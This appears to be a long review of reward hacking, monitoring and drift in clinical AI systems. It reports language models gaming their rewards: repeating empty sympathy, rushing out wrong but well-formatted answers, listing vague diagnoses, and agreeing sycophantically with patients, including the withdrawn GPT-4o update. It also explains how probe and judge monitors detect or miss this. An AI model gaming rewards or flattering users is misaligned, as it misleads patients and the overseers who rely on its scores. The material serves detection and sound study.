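Under the potential rule, an hour in which the patient's state doesn't change adds (γ − 1)Φ(s) to the reward. This is zero when γ = 1, and a small penalty when γ is below 1 and the potential is positive. The medR system also shrinks the potential as the stay goes on, which increases the penalty for waiting. As a side effect, once the potential is almost zero, the reward is nearly the same whether or not the patient recovers.

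In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the change in a potential Φ to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted extra terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. Developers can therefore give a policy faster feedback without creating a new way to exploit the reward.

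That guarantee does not apply to medR, which leaves death out of the reward. The change in potential becomes the main reward, so the policy can only be as good as the potential. For example, a potential based on scheduled blood tests would not prevent the hypothetical heparin pump from timing its doses to the tests.

medR also subtracts a charge for the intensity of treatment, because drugs can improve a measurement without improving the patient. A rule that pays one point whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 encourages a policy to push the pressure there with drugs. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained on hand-made rewards tended to choose higher doses than medR did.

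### How strong is the evidence for medR?

The researchers inferred that these policies hold patients in a stable state from how each reward behaved on recorded stays. They did not observe the policies doing so. They calculated how closely the total reward tracked survival and steady organ function, and how closely it tracked efficiency, meaning improvement for the dose given. Rewards that only added bonuses often tracked survival and organ function well but efficiency poorly. Such a reward gives credit for inefficient care, but the result doesn't show that a trained policy would provide that care.

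Removing the potential rule from medR lowered the correlation with survival in the ventilator task from 0.69 to 0.41, and the correlation with efficiency from 0.61 to 0.49. However, the researchers had chosen medR's reward functions for their high scores on these same measures, so the comparison favours medR.

To estimate how well each policy would have done, a second test gave more weight to past stays in which doctors had acted as that policy would. The researchers scored those stays with a separate reward written by DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Scores closer to zero are better.

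| Policy trained on | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Doctors' actual care) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate scores only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Sum of the two | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, reward written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis and ventilation, medR beat the sum by more than the statistical uncertainty. For dialysis, their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and a version of medR whose reward came from a different language model scored −39.5, worse than the sum. The paper cites the dialysis result as a sign of reward hacking, but it gives that claim no real support.

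The scoring method is open to doubt. Every policy scored higher than the doctors' actual care, including the survival-only policy, which the paper criticises for confusing luck with good treatment. The scores come from a reward that a language model wrote, so they are another proxy and can't establish that any of the policies would help patients.

### Format points without correct answers

In GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

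Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can turn a small bonus into a strong incentive. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, but eight of them earn 0.2 points for correct formatting. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +1. Eight correct answers would get the same advantage if they earned 1 point each and the other eight answers earned nothing.

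In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer difficult Chinese medical questions by searching the web. The model learned to rush out an answer, even a wrong one, before reaching its length limit, because a finished answer earned points for format. To fix this, they made every reward depend on correctness. A correct answer earns 1.0 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong one, and an incorrect answer earns nothing.

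The system scored 55.7 on a benchmark of 140 expert-checked questions, compared with 40.7 for the model it was built from. That gain also reflects new training data and an earlier stage of training on worked examples, so we can't tell from it how much the new reward contributed. The rule no longer rewards a well-formatted wrong answer. But it still gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so a medical assistant trained this way isn't penalized for guessing and has no incentive to say when it doesn't have an answer.

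*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes medical question-answering models that exploited their reward by answering without the required reasoning or ignoring the required structure. A composite reward reduced these violations in two small models, each with about 3 billion parameters, while accuracy remained good. Ratings from humans and a language-model judge supported the result, but the sample was small and the tests covered only these two kinds of hacking.

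### Vague diagnoses and rare diseases

An automatic check for correctness can have loopholes of its own when several wordings of an answer are acceptable. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. A larger language model checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list. If it is in position i, the reward is

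e^(−i/τ) ÷ [e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)]

where n is the length of the list and τ controls how quickly the credit falls with position. The formula favours short lists with the right answer near the top. With τ = 0.8, the value used for the first round of diagnosis, a list of four earns 0.72 if the first entry is right and 0.21 if the second is.

A list with only one entry scores the full 1.0 if the checking model accepts that entry. An entry as broad as "malignant tumour", if accepted, therefore scores higher than a careful list of four specific diseases with the right one first. The researchers found that their checker favoured vague descriptions that matched many diseases. The trained model also added rare diseases to every case, which they attribute to unusual cases in the training data. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex.

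The repair withholds credit for the diagnosis and subtracts 0.3 points when the checker finds that an entry is vague or contradicts the case or basic medical knowledge. To detect vagueness, the checker compares each entry with the diagnoses that the original doctors considered and rejected. An entry that also matches most of those is too broad to be useful. This comparison was possible for only 384 of the training cases (40%), because the rest had no list of rejected diagnoses.

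For the final evaluation, Hua and colleagues used three language models that had not served as the checker in training, and a human expert reviewed 50 cases. This lowers the risk that the model had only learned to get high scores from its checker. The trained model included the right diagnosis on its list more often than much larger models did, but that result reflects the whole training method and doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone.

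### Repeated sympathy

Doctor-R1 is a language model trained to question patients over several turns. In its training, described in *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays the patient and a third scores each reply on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. Early in training, Doctor-R1 repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information. The researchers noticed this because they were reading about 50 high-reward conversations a day.

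They responded by adjusting the weights and letting some negative scores override the rest. A negative safety score now sets the reward for a reply to −1, and a negative reasoning or accuracy score sets it to −0.75. Otherwise the reward is a weighted average in which empathy counts half as much as safety.

The weights probably discourage empty sympathy more than the veto does. A reply with full marks for empathy and zero for the other seven qualities doesn't trigger the veto, because zero isn't negative, but it scores only 0.08 out of 1 under the published weights. GRPO compares replies only with others in their group, however, so even a score of 0.08 could reinforce empty sympathy if the other replies were no better on the other seven qualities.

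Lai and colleagues say that later reviews confirmed the repair worked, but they do not report how often empathetic repetition occurred before and after it. They did train a version without the veto, which had a safety violation rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.8% for the full model. On 500 test cases, counting each case once, that would be nine violations against four, a difference that chance could explain. The scores also came from the model that supplied the reward in training, whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a rank correlation of about 0.24).

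### A judge that rewards agreement

Researchers found the cases so far while trying to build something else. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set out to produce reward hacking under controlled conditions, which makes its cause easier to establish. In their medical-chat experiment, a small language model answers questions that patients had posted on a medical website, and a larger model compares each answer with a physician's reply.

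The researchers added a leading question to each patient's message. Half suggested a correct conclusion and half an incorrect one. In one example, a patient asks which habits harm teeth, then suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer scored 1 point if it matched the physician's, 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 score was meant to imitate a faulty judge that over-rewards agreement.

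The correct answer always earns the most reward, but a model that always agrees with the patient earns 1 point when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, an average of 0.75. A model that ignores the patient's suggestion earns roughly its own accuracy, so it needs to be right about 75% of the time to match that. Before training, the model was right on about 25% of these questions, so agreeing was a much quicker way to raise the reward than learning medicine.

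Training made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a patient who was wrong. It also began to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, to overstate how serious a problem was, and to describe the correct diagnosis as unlikely. The judge compared only the medical content, so the reward did not directly favor flattering language.

The researchers then tested monitors, which check answers during training so that sycophantic ones can lose points or be removed from the training data. They ran each version ten times. The table gives changes, in percentage points, relative to training with the faulty judge and no monitor. A "probe" is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a "judge" is a language model that reads the answer.

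| Monitor | Change in sycophantic answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Improved probe | −22.4 | −1.2 |
| Improved judge | −23.2 | No effect |

The improved probe and the improved judge both reduced sycophancy to about the level of models trained without the leading questions. The first version of the probe had not reduced it at all, and the first version of the judge had reduced it only partly. The improvements included easier training questions and a lower threshold for flagging an answer. The lower threshold also led to many false positives. On test data, the improved probe flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others.

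Wong, Engels and Nanda measured accuracy on questions without any suggestion from the patient, as an ordinary medical benchmark would. Models that differed by more than 22 points in sycophancy differed by about one point or less in accuracy. A hospital that checked only benchmark accuracy would have had little chance of noticing the sycophancy.

A companion experiment on short biographies shows how a small flaw in the reward can lead a model to make more unsupported claims. With equal weights for detail, correctness and quality, the trained model made about six checkable claims per biography, and the checker found support for 49% of them. With the same prompts but double the weight on detail, it made about 14 claims, and the checker found support for only 11%. A designer could easily make the same choice for an assistant that writes patient summaries, where more detail looks like better work.

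These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already understood. In a commercial system, the flaw in the reward may be harder to identify, and there may be no version trained without that flaw to compare it with.

### A sycophantic update in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Wong, Engels and Nanda list the episode among recent reward hacks in leading models.

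The case shows that this kind of behaviour can get past a major developer and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis after the event rather than a controlled comparison. The same risk would arise if a vendor tuned a clinical assistant on doctors' approval ratings. A doctor may well prefer an answer that supports their existing plan, even though the assistant is most useful when that plan is wrong.

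## How can reward hacking be detected in a running system?

Most monitoring dashboards plot the quantity that developers trained the model on, because the database already holds it. If the model is exploiting that quantity, the plot looks fine, as it would for the hypothetical heparin pump. Catching the problem requires information that the proxy doesn't contain. To get it, someone has to measure an outcome separately, read cases, try to fool the scorer on purpose, or check how far the model has moved from doctors' existing practice.

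### Comparing the proxy with a separate outcome

The simplest check is to plot the proxy and a measure of the goal on one chart and look for periods when the proxy rises but the goal measure doesn't. If both fall, drift or a software fault is a more likely cause than reward hacking, because exploiting a proxy doesn't lower it.

The outcome used to check a proxy must not share the proxy's flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial gap in the cost-based risk score only because they had diagnoses, blood pressures and laboratory values as well as bills. The timing test for sepsis alerts applies the same principle by discarding scores that doctors' own orders could have influenced. A developer might have a second model grade a language-model assistant's answers, but this is a poor check if the grader was trained on the same kind of ratings, because it will probably also give padded answers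 high grades. Using two graders helps a little, because if only one shows the answers improving, at least one of them is unreliable.

Detecting a change in outcomes also requires a lot of patients. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed in about 2% of cases. A network of clinics would need about 13,800 patients before a software update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the comparison wouldn't establish the cause, because sicker patients in winter can also raise the failure rate. The clinics would need a group treated without the model over the same months, or at least an adjustment for severity.

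### Reading a random sample of cases

A person reading cases can notice a behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The number of cases depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no instance of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 2% of outputs, a reviewer must read 149 cases to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. If it appears in one output per thousand, the reviewer must read 2,995.

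Reviewing cases can't detect reward hacking, however large the sample, if the reviewer can't recognise it. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of cases and the reviewer recognises it half the time, the effective rate is 1%. Reviewing 149 cases then gives a 78% chance of catching it at least once, and a 95% chance requires 299.

Even an expert cannot detect some exploits by reviewing a single case. The racial gap in cost-based risk scores appeared only when researchers compared groups, and no individual patient's score looked wrong. A correct X-ray reading looks the same whether the model found the fracture or recognised the scanner. A sepsis alert that comes after the doctor's order looks like a success unless the reviewer can see when the doctor placed the order. Reviewers therefore need timestamps and an independent answer, such as a physician's reply to the same question. Hiding the model's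 score from reviewers also helps, since a high score could sway their judgement.

An audit that finds no reward hacking only puts an upper limit on its rate. Finding none in 149 cases rules out rates above about 2% with 95% confidence, or above about 4% if the reviewer catches half of the instances. These limits assume that the cases are independent. If the 149 replies come from ten long conversations, the evidence is weaker, because a model that flatters a patient once will probably do it again in the next reply. Tracking the rate over time requires far more cases. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 4%, reviewers would have to read about 1,140 cases before the change and another 1,140 after it.

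Doctor-R1's developers reviewed high-reward conversations each day. This is a sensible way to find exploits, because they should be most common where the reward is highest. But this sample can't be used to estimate how common exploits are overall, so a hospital would also want to review some random conversations.

Software can choose cases for review, but false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a clinic's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are sycophantic, and the clinic screens them with a probe like the improved one in the sycophancy experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda. That probe flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others. At those rates, it would flag 150 sycophantic answers and 4,704 others, so only about 3% of the flagged answers would be sycophantic, compared with 2% of answers picked at random. The probe's low threshold suits training, where a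 false alarm does little harm. A clinic paying clinicians to read the flagged answers would want a stricter threshold, but would then miss more sycophancy.

### Stress-testing the scorer

An evaluator stress test changes a feature of the output that shouldn't affect the score and checks whether the score changes. The evaluator is whatever produces the proxy, such as a language-model judge or an automatic format check. The tester copies a set of real outputs and alters only the irrelevant feature in each copy, such as its length or a sympathetic opening line. The evaluator scores both versions, and the tester calculates the average difference. It also helps to make some edits that keep the style but change a dose or a diagnosis. A sound evaluator gives nearly the same score when only the opening line changes and a much lower score when the dose is wrong.

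The faulty judge in the sycophancy experiment would fail such a test. The tester could keep a wrong answer and the physician's reply fixed and change only the patient's leading question. The wrong answer would score 0.5 when the patient's suggestion agreed with it and 0 when the suggestion contradicted it.

Other results need more interpretation. A stress test on formatting would flag the reward that Lin and colleagues used for their medical search system, but they deliberately gave a lower reward to correct answers in the wrong format. Somebody has to decide in advance which features should count, and people may reasonably disagree about a quality like empathy, which is part of good care. Edits can also be faulty. If shortening an answer removes a warning about side effects, the score should fall, so a clinician should check a sample of the edited pairs before anyone trusts the result.

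The test finds only the weaknesses that the tester thinks of. With Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks, the obvious test would have been to cover the metal marker in the corner, but a network could have passed that test and still recognised the hospital from the rest of the image.

A scorer can also be easy to fool even if no model has learned to fool it. To show that a model is exploiting the weakness, the tester needs separate evidence that the feature has become more common in the model's outputs, as flattering phrases did in the sycophancy experiment. A stress test needs no patient outcomes and runs on copies, so a hospital could repeat it after every update, but it requires access to the scorer, which a vendor may keep private.

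### Measuring the distance from known practice

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour, but an optimiser can find unusual behaviour where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Distance from ordinary behaviour is therefore a possible warning sign, and *Correlated Proxies* formalises this idea mathematically.

Take all the combinations of state and action that the base policy (here, doctors' current practice) meets, weighted by how often it meets them. Standardise the proxy reward and the true reward over those combinations, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is

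r = average of (standardised proxy reward × standardised true reward)

The proxy qualifies if r is above zero, and a policy π trained on it is reward hacking if J_true(π) < J_true(base). The definition does not limit how badly the proxy can fail in situations the base policy never reaches.

The distance uses the occupancy measure, μ(s, a), which is the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps usually counting for less. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy is

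χ² = average of [μ_new(s, a) ÷ μ_base(s, a) − 1]

where the average is over the situations that the new policy visits. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy often visits places that were rare before.

Comparing only the actions can miss a large change in patients' states. In an invented example, an insulin policy chooses the smaller of two doses 55% of the time, where doctors chose it 50% of the time. The divergence between those choices is only 0.01, which seems negligible. But the small underdoses add up, and if patients' glucose is now too high in half of all hours, compared with a tenth before, the divergence between the states is 1.78.

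The researchers tested this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy monitored glucose and gave insulin. The true reward reflected the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. They trained policies on the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measuring the distance either by actions alone or by states and actions together. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

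| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalty on distance in actions | −74.8 |
| Penalty on distance in states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the policy saved insulin but badly harmed the simulated patients. Penalising the distance in actions prevented this harm but did not improve on the base policy. When the penalty also covered states, the policy achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a hospital would have trouble finding if it can't observe the true reward.

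The experiment tested prevention during training, in simulation only. For monitoring, the useful part is a guarantee that the paper proves. Let G_proxy and G_true be the new policy's gains over the base policy, each in units of the base policy's standard deviation. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) × [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. At a divergence of 2, the true gain is at least 0.19, so the policy can't be hacking the reward. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so hacking is possible but far from certain.

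Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. They work out which of these would be worst for a given policy, then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. Their bound is

G_true ≥ r × G_proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_proxy²)

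Because of the subtraction under the last root, the newer bound does not penalize the part of a policy's movement that directly raises the proxy. In the example with a divergence of 2, this raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.19 to 0.20. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, G_proxy² ÷ (1 − r²), which is 2.78 here, so the newer bound adds nothing as a yes-or-no alarm.

It makes more difference in training. For a standardised proxy, the original method multiplies its distance penalty by √(1 − r²), while the newer one uses √(1 − r²) ÷ r. At a weak correlation of r = 0.3, the multipliers are 0.95 and 3.18, so the newer method keeps the policy much closer to known practice when the proxy is poor. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than the original method in five test environments, none of which involved real patients. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted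 sum of known features. Designers can use the worst-case weights to identify which features could reduce the policy's performance most.

To turn either bound into an alarm, a hospital would have to estimate both r and the divergence. Estimating r requires measurements of the true goal under the old practice. The simulation study estimated the divergence with a classifier trained to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and a hospital could train a similar classifier on its logs. But a harsh flu season would also make this year's patients differ from last year's, so drift can set off the alarm when the policy hasn't changed. If the model recommends something that doctors never did, the formula divides by zero and there is no guarantee.

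A policy can also differ greatly from clinicians' practice without being harmful. The vasopressin policy would have started the drug in far more patients than clinicians did, which may be an improvement. A distance alarm is best treated as a reason to read the unfamiliar cases. Whether the alarm catches reward hacking also depends on which states are recorded. For the heparin pump, the recorded test results would look more normal than before, and only the pulsed infusion rates would look strange.

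### Algorithms that keep learning during a trial

Some phone-based health programmes update their policies during use, so a new exploit could appear partway through. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh et al., 2024) describes the safeguards used in two trials of such programmes with real participants.

Oralytics encouraged better toothbrushing in 79 people at risk of dental disease, each for 70 days. An algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt to each person's phone, and it updated its policy weekly. Its reward was brushing quality in seconds, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush, minus a penalty for prompting. One part of the penalty applied if the person had recently received many prompts, and a second part applied if they were also already brushing well. Without this penalty, the algorithm could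 have gained a few seconds of brushing in the short term by sending prompts that people would soon learn to ignore. The system also capped the brushing score at 180 seconds, so very long sessions did not increase the reward further.

MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, each of whom took part for 30 days. It too decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and it was updated daily.

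Both algorithms chose the probability of sending a prompt, which the designers kept between 0.2 and 0.8. They set these limits to give later analyses enough statistical power, but the limits also stop a misguided policy from always or never prompting someone. Because chance still decides whether each prompt is sent, analysts can compare occasions with and without a prompt on any outcome the trial recorded, including outcomes that aren't part of the reward.

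The monitoring plan sorted problems by urgency.

- Red problems could affect participants or ruin the trial's data, such as far too many prompts or a failure to save records.
- Yellow problems stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example when sensor data didn't arrive.
- Green problems needed only a written record, so that analysts could allow for them later.

Staff also set fallback rules for each trial before launch. If the Oralytics algorithm couldn't get the data for a decision, it sent a prompt with a probability of 0.5. Every morning it also prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could use the latest saved version. When data arrived garbled, the system stored them but didn't learn from them. If a MiWaves update failed, the algorithm kept using its previous policy.

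These rules were used often. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice and lost its database connection three times. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's records were not updated to match, and the algorithm began assigning one person's treatment to another. The developers fixed this within a day. MiWaves also had two crashes caused by low memory. The team then added a memory alarm, which later gave a useful warning.

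The alarm for too many or too few prompts never went off in either trial, which is odd for MiWaves. Its published rule triggers an alarm when someone receives prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decision points in a week. With 14 decisions a week and a probability of 0.5, this would happen by chance in 1.3% of weeks, and any other probability would make it more frequent. Over four weeks and 122 people, at least six alarms would be expected. The rule in use may have been looser than the published one, or the alarm may have failed silently. Triggering an alarm on purpose before a trial starts would show whether it works as specified.

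The trials caught only faults in software or data. Their alarms had little chance of catching reward hacking, because none of them compared the reward with the goal. The MiWaves reward was engagement with the app, on the assumption that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. If the algorithm had found prompts that kept people using the app without reducing their cannabis use, no alarm would have gone off. Analysts could compare engagement with the cannabis use that participants reported during the trial, although people who stop using the app also stop reporting.

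Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, say the system should log every input, decision, software version and random seed, so that investigators can later replay a decision exactly. In Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers rebuilt the algorithm's parameters after each update and checked that they matched the logs. In a trial of HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, the algorithm used estimates when step counts arrived late, and the real counts later overwrote those estimates. As a result, nobody could reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions.

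### Separating hacking from drift and a broken data feed

Replaying decisions is also a good first step when a dashboard changes and nobody knows why. If the logged inputs don't match the original sensor or laboratory records, the feed is broken, and questions about the reward can wait. Two-sample tests, which check whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source, can confirm that the inputs have changed but can't identify the cause. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a maker of wearable devices may alter its step-counting method without telling anyone, making a change in the instrument look like drift in the participants.

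The patterns below are typical, but they can overlap. For instance, when Medicare's new sepsis codes changed the labels, a model that followed the codes could have kept scoring well on the proxy. For a frozen risk score, timing doesn't help detect proxy exploitation, because the shortcut has been present since the first day.

| Signal | Reward hacking | Drift | Broken data feed |
|---|---|---|---|
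| Proxy score | Rises or stays high | Often falls | Jumps or goes missing |
| Separate outcome | Flat or worse | Often worse | Unchanged until people act on bad outputs |
| Inputs | Change after the policy does | Change with patients, tests or coding | Blanks, duplicates or impossible values |
| Timing | Follows training or a policy update | Follows a season, merger or new practice | Follows an outage or software change |
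| Next check | Stress-test the scorer and read high-scoring cases | Compare recent patients with the training data | Compare logged inputs with the original records |

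## How do changes in patients, practice and equipment alter a model's behaviour?

A frozen risk score applies the same formula every day, so its output changes only when its inputs do. The same output can also become inaccurate if patients with those inputs start to do better or worse than they used to. Either can result from a change in which patients come to the hospital, how staff treat them, how machines and software record their data, or where the model runs.

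### Fewer cases, same model

Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that neither figure changes while the condition becomes rarer.

| Per 1,000 patients | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | about 47 | 49 |
| PPV | 47% | 20% |

When a condition becomes rarer, the number of false alerts barely changes, because most patients did not have the condition to begin with. But a nurse who used to find a real case in roughly one of every two alerts now finds one in every five.

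In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity also vary. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, specificity was 88% in the health system with the most sepsis and 96% in the one with the least, which kept the two systems' positive predictive values fairly close.

AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. When patients are more alike, their predicted risks are closer together and the model ranks them less well. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models. Their median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data, and about a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike.

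### Falling event rates and rising predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict kidney injury that began in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The incidence of these injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the study, as Van Calster and colleagues report, while the models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75. By the end, a model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter.

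All seven models overpredicted, but by different amounts. The error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. The paper links the overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how the inputs related to injury. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also covers models that predict death within 30 days. Among these, a form of regression that penalises large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so low drift isn't limited to the more complex methods.

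EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which would raise their scores. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

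Errors like this can affect assessments of surgeons as well as individual patients. If a hospital had used EuroSCORE to judge its surgeons at the end of that period, a unit with average results would have appeared to have 63% fewer deaths than expected.

### Changes in how staff work

Staff habits can also change a model's inputs directly. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when the test was ordered mattered more to a prediction than its result. A ward that moved its routine blood tests to the middle of the night could therefore raise its patients' scores without any of them getting sicker. Finlayson and colleagues also cite a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker.

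Slower changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis on earlier years' records at two German hospitals, then ran them on stored records from later years. The table compares the first and last test years, which were 2018 and 2021 at the community hospital and 2019 and 2021 at the specialist heart and diabetes centre.

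| Hospital and condition | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Community, delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Community, sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Specialist, kidney injury | 25.2% → 25.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Specialist, delirium | 3.3% → 2.9% | 20.6% → 20.5% | 0.95 → 0.94 |
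| Specialist, sepsis | 3.7% → 3.9% | 12.8% → 12.8% | 0.97 → 0.98 |

At the community hospital, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but 45% more patients triggered a sepsis alert. Even if the model caught every case, at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic. The researchers suggest that it came from longer records, since patients were staying longer and staff were entering more observations. Longer records can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the specialist centre, where alert rates hardly changed.

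Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect changes in coding, because they took the sepsis and delirium labels from diagnosis codes and the kidney-injury label from laboratory values, but they did not test this. In separate tests, they shrank the kidney-injury data and lowered its incidence to match delirium's, and neither produced a calibration shift.

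Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models remained just as useful clinically. They base this on net benefit, which adds up the correct alerts and subtracts a small penalty, set by the alert threshold, for each false one. At the community hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one correct alert offsets 36 false ones, so thousands of extra false alerts would hardly change the result. Staff who have to answer the alerts may weigh correct and false ones differently.

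### A new record system

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed the software that stored its intensive-care records. Heart rate was item 211 in the old system and item 220045 in the new one. For a model trained on item 211, that input was now blank for every new patient, although staff still measured heart rates.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how much models' performance fell over time, using 21,877 intensive-care stays. They needed special permission to see the true years, which the public database disguises. In the worst case, the AUROC of a model predicting death fell by 0.29, even though the researchers retrained it each year on all earlier records. Most of those records were still in the old format. Most models did not recover quickly, but one type of neural network began to recover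 after about two years of new data.

They then had experts group the 181 measurement codes into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. With this grouping, the largest drop was only 0.06. Since the patients were the same, most of the original loss must have come from the new codes rather than from changes in illness or care.

A mismatch can also exist from a model's first day in use. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at the University of Michigan that predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The model ran silently on live data for a year. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's stored records, a difference well within the margin of error. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, clearly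 worsened, from 0.163 to 0.189.

To find the cause, the researchers waited until the live year's data had reached the hospital's research database and ran the model on that version too. Both versions covered the same patients and care, so any difference in the results had to come from how the data were extracted. Extraction accounted for most of the gap. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database and went through more processing, while the live feed had to deliver them within eight hours. Staff may also enter a vital sign late and backdate it, which makes the stored record more complete than the data the live model received. If a hospital attributed the gap to changes in its patients and retrained the model on the research database, the extraction problem would remain.

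Retraining can also bring a trade-off when staff start measuring patients less often. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) examined models that use the timing of measurements as well as their values. The timing information lost its advantage when records became sparser. Retraining on sparse records restored that advantage but made predictions worse on complete records, which would be awkward for a hospital whose wards record at different rates.

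### New scanners and an old threshold

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service. On past images, the system recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic model.

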